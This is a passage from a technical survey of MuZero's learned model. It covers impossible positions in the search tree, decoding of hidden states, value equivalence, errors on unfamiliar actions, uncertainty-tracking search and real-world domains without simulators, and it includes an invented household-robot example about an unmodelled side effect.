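EfficientZero, which Ye and colleagues presented in *Mastering Atari Games With Limited Data* (2021), reduced the amount of play needed for training. With the same two hours of play as SimPLe, it beat the human baseline in both median and mean score. One of its changes constrains the hidden state by adding a loss term that pulls the predicted next state towards the network's encoding of the frame that actually came next. This ties the hidden state to the real game, although a person still cannot read it as an image of the screen.

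MuZero Unplugged can also learn entirely from recorded play. None of these versions goes back to using a rules engine in its search. By 2026, MuZero's 2019 scores were no longer records, and its design had become the basis of a family of methods, some of them for tasks outside games. Mandhane and colleagues, for example, applied one to video compression in 2022.

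## Illegal and impossible positions in MuZero's search tree

MuZero masks illegal moves only at the root of its search tree, so a deeper node may represent a position that no real game could reach. Match results cannot show how often this happens, because a program can play well even if some positions in its search are impossible. To find out, researchers have had to work out what the hidden states represent.

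### Imagined states and encoded states

*Visualizing MuZero Models* (de Vries, Voskuil and colleagues, 2021) plots the hidden states of small MuZero networks trained on two simple control problems. One was MountainCar, in which a weak car must rock back and forth in a valley until it can climb out. The car's position and velocity describe the situation completely. The hidden state had four or eight numbers, few enough for a three-dimensional plot to be useful.

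The trained network had recovered much of the car's position and velocity, although the loss had no term for either. However, its representation distorted the distances between states. It placed states with similar values close together, but it could place two states with nearly the same position and velocity far apart if the car needed a long manoeuvre to get from one to the other.

The researchers then traced a successful run through the hidden space in two ways. For the first path, they encoded every real observation with the representation function h. For the second, they encoded only the first observation and then applied the dynamics function g repeatedly, using the same actions. The paths separated, and the second, imagined path went through a completely different region. The same thing happened in repeated experiments.

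MuZero's loss permits this because it never compares one hidden state with another, and the prediction function f can learn to predict correct values from both regions. But this makes the search harder to inspect. Someone who had worked out what the encoded states mean could not assume that the same interpretation applies to the states in the tree, since all of them except the root come from the dynamics function g.

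To bring the paths together, de Vries and colleagues tried adding one of two terms to the loss:

contrastive term = Σₖ ‖h(oₜ₊ₖ) − sᵏ‖²

decoding term = Σₖ ‖oₜ₊ₖ − d(sᵏ)‖²

Here sᵏ is the hidden state after k imagined steps and oₜ₊ₖ is the real observation at that moment. The contrastive term penalises the distance between sᵏ and the encoding of oₜ₊ₖ. This term adjusts g but not the encoding of oₜ₊ₖ, since otherwise the network could reduce the penalty by encoding every observation in nearly the same way. The decoding term uses an extra network d, a *decoder*, trained to reconstruct oₜ₊ₖ from sᵏ.

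In MountainCar, both terms made MuZero learn faster, especially the contrastive one, though plain MuZero eventually reached the same score. Neither term helped in CartPole, a task of balancing a pole on a moving cart, which plain MuZero solved in roughly 75% of runs. The researchers suggest that the terms matter most when rewards are rare, since MountainCar has a single distant goal while CartPole gives a reward at every step.

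They also "blindfolded" the trained programs by showing them the real state only at regular intervals. All versions, including plain MuZero, still solved MountainCar with one observation every ten steps. One version with the contrastive term solved it with gaps of 200 steps, although the researchers ran this test only once. Plain MuZero's imagined states had drifted from the encodings but still led to the right actions, so drift in the hidden space does not by itself mean that the model's predictions are wrong.

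### Turning hidden states back into boards

A decoder can show directly what a hidden state contains. Guei, Ju and colleagues (2024), in *Demystifying MuZero Planning*, trained one alongside MuZero for each of five games. The games were Go on a 9 by 9 board, Gomoku on a 15 by 15 board (the first player to get five stones in a row wins), and the Atari games Breakout, Ms. Pacman and Pong.

They gave the decoder's error a weight of 1 in the board games and 25 in Atari, where the screens are harder to reconstruct. For Atari they also added a consistency term, which pulls imagined states towards encoded ones much as the contrastive term does. They checked whether these changes affected play before looking at any pictures.

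| Game | Score with decoder | Score without | Decoded from a real observation | What blurs as unrolling continues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go | 1,089 Elo | 1,000 Elo | Stones accurate | Stones, by 20 steps |
| Gomoku | 1,049 Elo | 1,000 Elo | Mostly accurate, some false stones | Stones, by 20 steps |
| Breakout | 359 | 383 | Ball missing | Paddle, blocks, score |
| Ms. Pacman | 4,529 | 3,733 | Moving objects unclear | Pacman, ghosts, score |
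| Pong | 19.7 | 20.1 | Ball blurred | Ball, score |

Guei and colleagues decoded hidden states after 0, 1, 5, 10 and 20 applications of g. In the board games, the decoded images stayed clear for a few steps but were blurry by 20. The Atari images had more errors at every stage, mainly in small moving objects. In Breakout, the decoder failed to reproduce the ball, which the player has to hit, even before any unrolling.

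The researchers also unrolled whole games from first move to last and plotted the decoded pictures as paths. In Go and Gomoku, these paths stayed close to those of the real games. In Atari, they did so only when g had run for five steps, the length used in training. Guei and colleagues conclude that in board games the network "effectively learns the game rules". This is a strong conclusion to draw from a plot that keeps only the main ways in which boards differ, because a single misplaced stone could decide the game but would hardly show in the plot.

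They attribute the gap between board games and Atari to the visual complexity of the screens, but a difference in how much the moves specify probably contributes too. The dynamics function g receives every move as an input, and in Gomoku a move specifies exactly where the new stone goes. Since stones never move, the board after 20 steps is the old board plus the 20 stones listed in the input. In Go, the network must also work out captures. In Ms. Pacman, the player's actions don't directly specify where the ghosts will go, so g must predict their movement.

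The decoder did worse on positions from the earliest training games, which the final network no longer encountered. It added false stones to the boards and left bricks, ghosts and balls out of the screens. Guei and colleagues also compared the unrolling error over 500 early games and 500 recent ones, and found it was generally larger in the early games. They cite *What model does MuZero learn?* (2023) as evidence that MuZero struggles to estimate values in unfamiliar states.

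These networks were much smaller than DeepMind's. The board-game versions had 3 blocks of layers and trained with 16 simulations per move, compared with 16 blocks and 800 simulations in the original. A larger network might represent the board more accurately and for longer, but chess and full-sized Go also have more to represent.

Training the decoder alongside the model also changes the model, because the decoder's error flows back into h and g and favours hidden states from which a picture is easy to recover. The original MuZero was not trained this way, so its hidden states may be harder to read. In Breakout, the decoded screens were mostly wrong when the decoder's weight was 15 or below and much better when it was 25 or above. The game scores ranged from 331 to 384 across all the settings, with no clear trend. In Go, weights below 1 produced misplaced stones around a *ko*, a position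 in which the rules forbid a player to recapture a stone immediately. An error there can change which moves are legal.

An earlier experiment in *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning* (2020) also found that training MuZero to predict observations made its model slightly more accurate without changing its behaviour much. But two networks can play alike and still represent the game differently. Guei and colleagues did not report a more direct test, which would be to train an ordinary MuZero, freeze it, and only then train a decoder on its hidden states.

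### Stones on occupied points and play after the end

Guei and colleagues then decoded the nodes of a Gomoku search tree. For each node, they drew the true board, obtained by playing the moves that led there, beside the board decoded from the hidden state. Five of the ten nodes they show, including the root, had valid positions and accurate decoded boards, while the other five had impossible positions.

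At one node, the search had placed a stone on an occupied point. This position cannot exist in Gomoku, so the value that the search backs up from the node does not correspond to the value of any real position. The board decoded from the node was blurred.

The remaining four nodes came after the end of the game. In one, Black had made five in a row and White had then done the same. A program that only looked for five white stones in a row might have scored this as a win for White. MuZero's value still favoured Black, and did so more strongly at the nodes further down. The decoded boards at all four nodes were blurred too.

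The share of such nodes grew as the real game neared its end and as the search ran longer, up to the 1,600 simulations tested. This happens because MuZero's search does not treat the end of a game specially. When a simulation returns to a finished game, it must still add a node below that position, so it plays another stone. If the search finds a winning move and keeps returning to it, each return can add another impossible position.

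Nodes past the end of the game do little damage if their values still match its result. To test this, Guei and colleagues took 500 recent games, unrolled each from the first move to the end, and then continued for another 100 steps. The values remained accurate for about 10 steps past the end, even though training had unrolled only five steps at a time. Beyond that, they became less reliable.

The researchers counted the nodes beyond the end of the game but not the illegal moves made before it, so there is no similar reassurance about stones placed on occupied points.

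Blur alone cannot identify an illegal position, because valid positions also became blurred after 20 steps. Guei and colleagues did not measure how often a blurred board meant an impossible position. They take the blur to mean that MuZero is unfamiliar with the states that decode to blurred boards. However, the decoder trained only on positions from real games, so the blur may come from the decoder's lack of training on those states as well as from anything missing in them.

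### Checking the tree against the real rules

The search tree records the moves that lead to each node, so a person can find illegal nodes by replaying those moves in a rules engine, without reading any hidden states. Wang (2022) did this for the game Breakthrough in *MooZi*, a master's thesis on an open-source program based on MuZero. In Breakthrough, the first player to get a piece to the opponent's home row wins. On Wang's 5 by 5 board, the program had about 300 possible actions, of which 5 to 12 were legal in a typical position.

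Wang calls a node that doesn't correspond to a legal position a "delusion". Early in training, the trees were full of delusions with arbitrary values and rewards. But in a tree from a well-trained network, every node was either a legal position or a correct prediction that the game had ended, and every predicted reward was within 1% of the real one. The tree reached the end of the game, far beyond the five steps used in training. This is one example from a small game, so it doesn't show how often a learned model follows the rules this closely.

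In a very small game, researchers can compare a learned model with the true game at every reachable position. *NashDreamer* (2026) reports such a comparison for a three-card game. The paper's program learned a model that matched the true game within the chosen tolerance. DreamerV3 also learned the optimal policy, but its model included random branching that the real game did not have. The extra branches were harmless duplicates, and the difference was not visible in how the two programs played.

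Both checks require written rules to compare the learned model with. They work for board games, where a rules engine could have run the search in the first place, but not for environments whose rules no one has written.

### Why the search can still choose well

In Go and Gomoku, MuZero plays well using a model that becomes less accurate with depth. Guei and colleagues explain that errors in opposite directions tend to cancel when the search averages them. Silver and colleagues made a similar argument for AlphaZero.

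Suppose the true value of a move is 0.50 and four simulations return 0.70, 0.40, 0.65 and 0.25. The individual estimates are wrong by 0.175 on average, but their mean is 0.50. If every estimate were instead 0.175 too high, the mean would be 0.675, and further simulations with the same error would not improve it.

The researchers put the argument formally. After n simulations of a move, its mean value is

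X̄ = μ + Δ, with Δ = (δ₁ + … + δₙ) / n

where μ is the true expected value and each δ is the error in one estimate. They combine this with a theorem about UCT, a form of tree search older than AlphaZero's. As the number of simulations grows, the probability that UCT picks a move other than the best one falls to zero. The errors leave this result intact if Δ also falls to zero. The argument therefore allows individual errors to grow with depth, as long as they average out.

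Guei and colleagues compared values computed from real observations with values computed by unrolling the dynamics model. They averaged both over N consecutive positions, with N set to 1, 15 and 30. In the board games, search trees have an average depth of about 15 with 400 simulations and about 30 with more than 10,000.

In Go the error was much smaller with N at 15 or 30 than with N at 1, as it should be if the argument is correct. In Gomoku the error also fell as N increased, but it levelled off at around 0.2. In Pong averaging made no real difference, because the imagined values were consistently too high or too low, though only by a limited amount. A constant error like this need not hurt play, because the search chooses between moves by comparing their values, and adding the same amount to every value leaves their order unchanged.

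The evidence for errors cancelling is weaker than the Go result suggests. The measurements followed moves from recorded games, whereas a search tends to select moves that the network rates highly, including those it overrates. The search visits overrated moves more often, and their errors can push the mean upwards. The recorded games also contained no illegal moves, so the test did not measure errors at impossible nodes.

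The comparison also did not detect errors that the network makes on real positions. It used the network's own values for the real observations as the standard, so a misjudgement present in both sets of values did not show up in the result. KataGo made this kind of mistake when it overrated its ring of stones, even with millions of visits per move.

The theorem also describes what happens as a search runs without limit. In MuZero's tree, such a search would eventually try every illegal move below the root, so even with perfect averaging it would find the best move for a game that permits those moves.

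Guei and colleagues tested whether longer searches improve play by varying the number of simulations per move and comparing the results with play at 400. Play in Go and Gomoku improved with more simulations. Scores in Pong stayed the same because the program already achieved the best possible score. In Breakout and Ms. Pacman, play became worse once the number of simulations reached the thousands.

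Guei and colleagues suggest that accumulated errors in the values eventually harmed the search. This is plausible, because in the decoded screens for these games the ball was missing and the ghosts were unclear. Illegal moves are unlikely to be the cause, because an Atari game accepts every joystick action at any time. But the researchers had measured how errors average out only in Go, Gomoku and Pong, the games with the more reliable models, so they did not show that errors failed to cancel in the two games where longer searches did harm.

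In Atari, the performance of DeepMind's larger networks had levelled off at about 100 simulations. The later result was that, with a poor enough model, more search can make a program play worse.

### Predicting which moves are legal

MuZero avoids illegal moves below the root only because its learned policy prior gives them low probability. *Assessing Policy, Loss and Planning Combinations in Reinforcement Learning* (Oliveira and Oliveira, 2022) proposes learning the legal moves separately. Its network has an extra output, the predicted mask M, which gives each action a number between 0 (illegal) and 1 (legal) at every node.

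Unlike the policy prior, a mask distinguishes illegal moves from legal moves that the search found to be terrible. MuZero's policy target gives almost no probability to either. A mask also lets other kinds of planner use the model, including those that expand every action to a fixed depth without a policy prior. Training still requires a real environment that reports which moves are legal.

The planner adjusts the value Q of each action using the mask:

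adjusted value = M · Q + (1 − M) · c

Here c is a penalty. With a perfect mask, M is 1 for a legal move, which keeps its value, and 0 for an illegal move, whose value becomes c. In theory c should be minus infinity, so that the planner never chooses an illegal move. But predicted masks are imperfect, as Oliveira and Oliveira note, so they use a milder penalty, such as the lowest reward the environment can give.

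For example, suppose the network gives a legal move a mask value of 0.95 and mistakenly gives an illegal one 0.90. If c were minus infinity, both adjusted values would be minus infinity, because neither mask value is exactly 1, and the planner would reject both moves. If c is −1 and the network values the legal move at 0.4, its adjusted value is 0.95 × 0.4 − 0.05, or 0.33. If the network values the illegal move at 0.8, its adjusted value is 0.90 × 0.8 − 0.10, or 0.62, so the planner ranks it above the legal move.

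Oliveira and Oliveira tested the idea on tic-tac-toe against a scripted opponent that blocked threats but otherwise played at random. Their best programs averaged 0.48, close to the score of about 0.5 they expected from a very good player. Their experiments compared planners, losses and policies, all of which used the learned mask, so the scores do not show how much the mask contributed or how often it was wrong.

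Rounding each prediction to a firm yes or no would still leave errors. A predictor that classified 99.9% of actions correctly would make between four and five mistakes per node on MuZero's list of 4,672 chess moves. Some mistakes would let illegal moves into the tree, and others would remove legal ones, which can be worse. Without a mask, MuZero may still discover a good move that has a low prior, but if a firm mask wrongly excludes the only defence to a threat, the search can never consider it.

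A mask computed from a hidden state can also be no more accurate than that state. *Look-ahead Reasoning with a Learned Model in Imperfect Information Games* (2025) presents a program with a learned legal-actions function and a dynamics function that also predicts whether the game has ended. During play, it plans without a simulator or written rules. Its legal-actions function trains on states encoded from real observations, but the search must apply it to imagined ones. The drift that de Vries and colleagues found would make this unreliable, so the program has a loss term that pulls each imagined state towards the encoding of the observation that actually followed. Any remaining error carries over into the mask. If the dynamics function fails to record a capture, for example, even a flawless legal-actions function will list moves for the wrong board.

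## Behaviour the learned model has not seen

MuZero's training games contain no illegal moves. They also omit most legal play, because the program learns only from moves that its own search chose. The learned model may therefore predict the result of a strange legal move less accurately than that of a good one, whereas a rules engine computes both exactly.

### Value equivalence

Schrittwieser and colleagues described value equivalence informally, as a match between the total rewards of paths through the model and through the real environment. Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, gave it a formal definition. They start from the *Bellman operator*, which values a state by looking one step ahead:

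T(π, v)(s) = E[ r(s, a) + γ v(s′) ]

Here π is a policy, a is an action drawn from it, s′ is the next state, and v is any function that assigns a number to each state. E stands for the average over everything that could happen. Putting a model's rewards and transitions in place of the environment's gives the model's own operator, Tₘ. The model is value equivalent to the environment, with respect to a set of policies Π and a set of functions V, if

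Tₘ(π, v) = T(π, v) for every π in Π and every v in V

Suppose an action leads with equal probability to a room worth 10 or a room worth 0, while a model predicts that it always leads to a third room worth 5. With no reward on the way and no discount, both operators give 5, so the model is equivalent for this function even though it is wrong about where the action leads. If V also includes a function that equals 1 in the first room and 0 in the other two, the environment's operator gives 0.5 and the model's gives 0, so the equivalence fails.

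Adding policies or functions therefore rules out models. Grimm and colleagues prove that if the sets contain all policies and all functions, only a perfect model remains. They also point out that when there are fewer independent policies than actions, no set of functions can determine what every action does. For example, a policy that never turns left can't be used to test what the model predicts for turning left.

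The 2020 paper presents this freedom as an advantage for small models. On three simple tasks, models trained for value equivalence led to better policies than models trained to predict the next state, especially when the researchers limited the models' capacity.

*Proper Value Equivalence* (Grimm, Barreto and colleagues, 2021) relaxed the condition. A *properly* value-equivalent model must give each policy in Π the same long-run value as the environment does, but its individual steps need not match. If Π contains every deterministic policy, the best policy in such a model is also the best in the environment. Leaving out one policy can break this guarantee, because the missing policy may be the only optimal one.

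Even a model that meets this condition for all policies can break the rules of its environment. Grimm and colleagues trained one on a grid of four rooms, then followed the environment's best policy in the model. The path included many diagonal steps, which the real grid does not permit, even though the model was trained to give every policy the correct value. *Proper Value Equivalence* explains that the errors must balance out. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) calls this kind of model a "task-relevant misspecification".

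MuZero's training requires much less than equivalence for all policies. Grimm and colleagues show that minimising a simplified version of MuZero's loss pushes the model towards proper equivalence for one policy, the one currently playing the training games. The equivalence also holds only for the reward used in training, since a value is a sum of those rewards. If the reward changes, the model may give wrong values even for a familiar policy.

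The researchers tried to widen the set by storing past policies and their value functions and training the model on those too. This slightly improved MuZero's median score on the 57 Atari games after 500 million frames of play. The 2020 paper had suggested that MuZero's original training might already cover enough policies and functions for planning in complex environments.

### Errors on unlikely actions

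In *What model does MuZero learn?*, Jinke He and colleagues tested how accurate the model remains when actions depart from the current policy. They trained 30 MuZero programs on Cart Pole, 30 on a deterministic version of the spacecraft game Lunar Lander, and 20 on Breakout, saving each program's network at several points in training. During training, they unrolled the model for ten steps in the first two tasks and five in Breakout.

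To test a model, the researchers took a real state and a sequence of actions and compared the total reward in the real environment with the total the model predicted. If the real rewards are 1, 1 and 0 and the predicted ones are 1, 0.9 and 0.4, the undiscounted totals are 2 and 2.3, so the error is 0.3.

The first test measured each model's errors on the behaviour of the policy that had produced its training data. The errors were close to zero over short sequences but grew with length, even though no sequence was longer than those used in training. The models were therefore not fully value equivalent even for these policies.

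Next they tried every possible sequence of eight actions in Cart Pole and four actions in the other two games, and ranked the sequences by how likely the program was to choose them. In all three games, the error was larger for less likely sequences. This pattern seemed to become clearer with training, possibly because the program's choices became more predictable.

Many of those sequences were ones no sensible player would choose, so the researchers also tested the models on better play. They used the model from one point in training to evaluate the same program's policy from another point. Each model was most accurate for the policy from the same point in training. In Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, early models made large errors on later policies, which played better. The effect was weaker in Breakout, where five steps may be too few for different policies to earn different rewards. With sequences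 of 50 steps, the errors were much larger in all three games and the mismatch between models and policies was greater.

These errors limit what planning can discover. If the model predicts a low reward for a better way of playing, searching longer will not reveal that it is better.

### Searching without the policy prior

Jinke He and colleagues then tested how well the models supported planning on their own, without the policy prior and value network that normally guide MuZero's search. They gave every action the same prior and replaced each value estimate with a *random rollout*, which plays random actions in the model and adds up the predicted rewards. They limited planning to 16 steps in Cart Pole, 128 in Lunar Lander and 32 in Breakout. For comparison, they ran the same search with the true model of each game.

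In Cart Pole, this free search worked somewhat with the learned model, but much less well than with the true one. In Lunar Lander and Breakout, it failed completely with the learned model.

The results improved when the researchers restored the policy prior but kept the random rollouts. Search in the learned model beat the prior alone in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, though the gain was much smaller than with the true model. In Breakout, search improved with more simulations but never beat the prior alone.

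Jinke He and colleagues conclude that MuZero's policy prior keeps the search where the model is accurate, as well as saving time. The prior learns to imitate the program's own behaviour, and the model is most accurate on that behaviour. In Cart Pole, after 2,000 training steps, the search stayed closer to the program's usual choices with the prior than without it, and the model's errors along the search paths were smaller. This is direct evidence for the explanation, but it comes from one simple task early in training.

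The prior restrains the search only by favouring the program's usual actions, whether or not they are acceptable. If someone bans the usual action at the root, the search must plan with alternatives on which the model is probably less accurate. AlphaZero's network might also misjudge those alternatives, but its engine would still compute the positions exactly.

The free search was designed to be a severe test. The complete MuZero, with its value network, played substantially better than the policy prior alone throughout training in all three games. The researchers note that the value network may account for some of this advantage. They suspect the learned model helps mainly by giving the network a richer way to represent values and policies, and less by letting the search find new behaviour.

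### What planning contributes

*On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning*, by Jessica Hamrick and colleagues at DeepMind, measures how much MuZero gains from search at each stage. It covers eight tasks: Ms. Pacman, the Atari game Hero, a simplified Pacman called Minipacman, the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, Go on a 9 by 9 board, and three control tasks with simulated bodies. MuZero uses search to compute its policy targets, to choose moves in training games, and to choose moves after training. The researchers removed these uses in turn and scaled the scores so that an untrained program gets 0% and the full MuZero gets 100%.

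| Where the program used full search | Median score |
|---|---|
| Nowhere (one step of look-ahead for the policy targets) | 46.7% |
| Moves in training games | 66.7% |
| Policy targets | 68.5% |
| Policy targets and moves in training games | 90.3% |
| All of these and moves after training | 100% |

Search helped mostly during training. A network trained with search usually played nearly as well without it at test time, with two clear exceptions. In 9 by 9 Go, MuZero won 72% of its games against Pachi, a program of strong amateur level, but only 40% without search. In Acrobot, where the program must swing a two-part pendulum upright, the network alone reached about a third of the full program's score.

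Longer searches after training helped little. With 625 simulations per move, the median score across the tasks tested was 4.7 percentage points lower than with the usual number. Searching with the true simulator instead of the learned model improved on the usual result by only about 2 points. The simulator more than doubled the score on Ms. Pacman, but it contains information that the screen does not show, such as when the ghosts will stop being edible.

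Hamrick and colleagues also replaced MCTS with breadth-first search, which ignores the policy prior and tries every action at one level before going deeper. Performance fell sharply, even with the true simulator. Sokoban has five actions, so five simulations are enough to try each one once. Choosing the action with the highest value after those five simulations gave much worse results than following the prior.

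When this search used the true simulator, its only learned part was the value function. The researchers infer that the value function makes larger errors after actions the program rarely takes. An exact rules engine does not correct these errors, so AlphaZero would still have some of the difficulty with unfamiliar behaviour. The policy prior steers the search away from the value function's errors as well as the model's.

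Tests in new surroundings revealed errors in both the learned model and the network's judgement. The researchers trained Minipacman programs on 5, 10 or 100 mazes and tested them on others. Search with the learned model improved scores slightly up to 125 simulations, but scores fell sharply beyond that. With the true simulator, the gains were somewhat larger, and scores did not begin to fall until 3,125 simulations. Even so, scores levelled off far below those a program could achieve by training on the new mazes.

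### Reconciling these results with Go

In full-sized Go, by contrast, MuZero's learned model supported searches about 100 times longer than those used in training, and the program grew stronger with longer searches, as AlphaZero did with an exact engine. The Go experiment kept the policy prior and the value network, so the search concentrated on moves that a strong player would consider, whereas Jinke He and colleagues' free search explored moves without that guidance. A model that is accurate for sensible play and unreliable elsewhere could produce both results.

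The Go model may also be better at predicting unusual moves. A stone placed on an empty point changes the board in much the same way whether the move is good or bad. In Lunar Lander, a strange sequence of thrusts can put the craft at a speed and angle that rarely occurred in training. DeepMind's Go network was also much larger than the networks in the Cart Pole tests, whose hidden states had eight numbers.

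An experiment could separate these explanations. Researchers could take a trained Go network, start from positions reached by legal but very unlikely moves, and run two searches. One would use the dynamics function to predict each new state, as MuZero does. The other would compute each position with a rules engine and encode it with the same network. If the two searches played equally well even with a uniform prior, the model would have learned Go well beyond the kinds of moves it usually plays. If the first search played worse, the policy prior would explain much of MuZero's success with long searches. A small board would be best, since a uniform prior over the 361 points of a full-sized board would waste most of the search. Jinke He and colleagues did not include Go, and Hamrick and colleagues left it out of their experiments with longer searches.

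### An invented example: the broken vase

A learned model can also leave out a consequence of behaviour that appears often in its training data. Suppose a household robot running a program like MuZero earns a reward of 10 for carrying a cup from the kitchen to the study. It can go by the hall or through a narrow passage, and both routes take three steps. The robot always knocks over a vase in the passage, but the vase does not affect the reward, and the broken pieces never get in the robot's way.

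| After the delivery | By the hall | Through the passage |
|---|---|---|
| Reward earned | 10 | 10 |
| Value of what follows | 0 | 0 |
| Best next action | Wait | Wait |
| Hidden state that the loss allows | s | s |
| Vase | Intact | Broken |

MuZero's loss covers only the first three rows. The vase appears in the robot's camera images, but nothing in the loss requires the hidden state to record it, so the dynamics function can end both routes in the same state s. Grimm and colleagues prove more generally that if part of the environment never affects the value of any policy, a properly equivalent model can predict anything about that part and still allow perfect planning for the original reward. A real network might retain some information about the vase, but its training would not ensure this.

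Suppose the owner now adds a rule that the robot must not break the vase. A program that checks hidden states for breakage gives one answer for s, so it accepts both routes or rejects both. Training a decoder on the finished model would not help. If the vase was broken in half of the decoder's examples of s, its best prediction would be a 50% chance of breakage for either route.

The owner can still ban the action by masking "enter the passage" at the root of the search. This keeps the robot out, but MuZero has no mask below the root, so from the kitchen the search still values a plan through the passage at 10. The robot may therefore walk to the entrance before it has to turn back. If someone moved the vase to the hall, the ban on the passage would remain in force, but the robot could break the vase without violating it.

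With a rules engine that records whether the vase is intact, the owner could add one line that forbids any action that would break the vase. The next search would apply the rule at every depth and choose the hall. This wouldn't work if a programmer concerned only with cups had left the vase out of the engine, but a person could discover that omission by reading the code.

The owner could also retrain the robot without breaking any more vases. MuZero stores its observations, so someone could find the images that show the vase breaking, subtract a penalty from the rewards at those moments, and train the network again. But labelling and training take time, and the robot could still consider the action, though it would learn to expect a penalty for it.

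### Preserving more of the observation

One way to reduce the problem is to make the hidden state keep more of what the program observes. De Vries and colleagues tested a decoding term that would penalise two different images sharing the state s, because a decoder cannot reproduce both from the same numbers.

Hamrick and colleagues found that a similar term changed MuZero's behaviour little overall, but rapid learning began sooner in four of the five tasks they tried it on. In Acrobot, the version that used search only for its policy targets earned almost no reward without the term but began to earn rewards with it. Jinke He and colleagues did not test such terms, but they suggest that predicting observations could help a model generalise when data is scarce.

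However, a decoding term does not guarantee that the hidden state will include the vase. If the vase covers only a few pixels, leaving it out adds little to the error. In Guei and colleagues' Breakout experiment, the decoder left out the ball even though the player's score depends on it. Giving the term more weight might help, but Guei and colleagues warn that too much can make training unstable.

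A consistency term, which trains each imagined state to match the encoding of the real observation, gives weaker protection. If the representation function encodes a room the same way with and without a vase, the imagined state can match that encoding perfectly and still contain no information about the vase.

The formal definition of value equivalence allows a more specific remedy. If V includes a function that equals 1 when the vase is broken and 0 otherwise, an equivalent model must predict breakage correctly for the policies in Π. In practice, designers would train the network to predict the vase's state as an extra output. They would have to think of vases before training, whereas a term that preserves the whole image might keep information about objects nobody had listed.

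### Searches that track uncertainty

Unfamiliar behaviour needs a different remedy, because the search treats the model's guesses about it like well-tested predictions. *Epistemic Monte Carlo Tree Search* (Oren, Spaan and colleagues, 2022) proposed a search that distinguishes the two by tracking epistemic uncertainty, which comes from a lack of data.

Their method estimates the variance of each predicted reward and value, which is a measure of how far the prediction could be off. It gets these estimates partly from how often the program has met similar states, either by counting visits or with a second network whose errors are large on unfamiliar inputs. The search then passes the variances up the tree along with the values:

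variance at a node = variance of the reward + γ² × variance at the next node

Suppose a path has two predicted rewards with variances of 0.01 and 0.04, and ends in a value with a variance of 0.25. Without a discount, the variances add up to 0.30 at the top of the path, which gives a standard deviation of about 0.55. The search averages these standard deviations over all simulations of a move to get σ. It then chooses moves by the usual formula, with Q + βσ in place of Q.

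The sign of β determines whether the search favours or avoids uncertain moves. Suppose a familiar move has a Q of 0.50 and a σ of 0.05, while an unfamiliar one has a Q of 0.60 and a σ of 0.55. With β at 1, their adjusted values are 0.55 and 1.15, so the search favours the unfamiliar move. With β at −1, the values are 0.45 and 0.05, so it favours the familiar one.

Oren and colleagues tested only the exploring version. In one task, it had to write short programs in SUBLEQ, a language with a single instruction, and was rewarded only for a correct program. The shortest known solution to the harder of two problems has six steps, which leaves about 16 million possibilities to search. AlphaZero found a correct program after far fewer attempts when its search tracked uncertainty.

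The other task, Deep Sea, is a grid in which a program moves down one row at each step and must keep choosing the correct side to reach a distant reward. Small penalties along the correct path discourage it from continuing. Ordinary AlphaZero failed at every grid size, except in one lucky run on the smallest. MuZero learned the task with the new search, even though it also had to learn the transitions. A version of MuZero that estimated uncertainty but did not pass it through the search solved the 40-row grid in two of five runs and the 50-row grid in none.

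For SUBLEQ, the researchers also had to train a separate policy prior for exploration, because the ordinary prior can steer the search away from unfamiliar moves. This fits Jinke He and colleagues' finding that the prior keeps the search close to familiar behaviour.

A negative β would make that caution explicit by applying a measured penalty to unfamiliar moves instead of favouring habitual ones. Oren and colleagues propose it for learning from recorded data, where a program cannot check its guesses by acting, but they report no experiment with it. With a learned dynamics function, the uncertainty estimates also have to work on abstract hidden states, and uncertainty should grow as the search looks further ahead. The paper outlines a way to handle this growth, but its MuZero experiments did not use it.

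Even a reliable cautious search would not protect the vase. After a thousand trips through the passage, the robot's predictions of reward would be accurate and their uncertainty low, so the search would not avoid that route.

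## Video encoding, cooling plants and fusion: which domains have a simulator

Board games have exact rules, so planning in them doesn't require a learned model. Schrittwieser and colleagues had in mind domains without exact rules, such as robotics, industrial control and intelligent assistants. In their 2020 announcement, they also look ahead to "messy real-world environments".

A domain can lack a simulator because nobody knows exactly how it behaves, because part of its state is hidden, or because people react to what the program does. Simulation may also require too much computation, and sometimes nobody has specified the reward. A learned model helps with only some of these problems.

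### Why real domains lack simulators

*Challenges of Real-World Reinforcement Learning* (Dulac-Arnold, Mankowitz and Hester, 2019) gives an early systematic list of the obstacles. It extends a list of four that Hester and Stone had made for robots:

- The program has to learn from the logs of an earlier controller.
- It gets few trials on the real system.
- States and actions have many dimensions, often with continuous values.
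- The program must never, or only rarely, break safety constraints.
- It cannot observe the whole state, or the system changes over time.
- The reward has several competing parts, or nobody has specified it.
- Operators want to understand the program's decisions.
- The program has to decide in real time.
- Sensors, machinery and rewards respond with delays.

Dulac-Arnold and colleagues say that good simulators are rare for physical machines, for software systems and for services that interact with users. Some systems are too complex to model properly, such as a data centre's cooling plant or a soft object that bends in a robot's grip. Others vary too much. A robot arm might have to assemble any object it is given, and modelling each one would be impractical.

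A simulator can also go out of date, for example when a pump wears out. A learned model has an advantage here because it can keep training on new measurements.

Hidden variables are harder to deal with. Even an exact simulator would need starting values for the wear in a robot's joints or the deposits inside a pipe, and operators usually don't measure these. A learned model can infer some of them from recent history, but Schrittwieser and colleagues note that their method does not directly address games with hidden information, such as poker.

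When a program deals with people, the hidden state includes what they are thinking. A person may take weeks to respond to a recommendation, and nobody can return them to the same state of mind to test a different recommendation. A model could learn from records of past users how people usually react, but those reactions may change once people get used to the program.

Computing time is a separate problem. Physicists know the main equations for a plasma in a magnetic field, but a computer can take seconds to simulate the plasma's next ten-thousandth of a second. A learned model could approximate the result faster.

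A learned model does not help when the reward is missing. MuZero learns to predict the rewards its environment returns, so someone has to define them first. According to Dulac-Arnold and colleagues, the owners of a system often don't know clearly what they want to optimise, and after a program has been improving one measure for a while, they discover others that matter too. Even a perfect simulator of the house would not have solved this problem for the owner of the robot that broke the vase.

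In 2020, *An empirical investigation of the challenges of real-world reinforcement learning* (Dulac-Arnold, Levine and colleagues) turned the list into a public set of test tasks. The tasks run in simulation, so researchers can study most of the obstacles separately, but many of the real systems have no simulator.

### Video compression

*MuZero with Self-competition for Rate Control in VP9 Video Compression* (Mandhane, Zhernov and colleagues, 2022) applies MuZero to a practical task outside games. VP9 is a video format, and libvpx is an open-source encoder for it that popular video services use. For every frame, the encoder needs a *quantization parameter* (QP), a whole number from 0 to 255. A lower QP preserves more detail but uses more bits. The user sets a target bitrate, the number of bits available per second of video, and the aim is to get the best picture within that limit.

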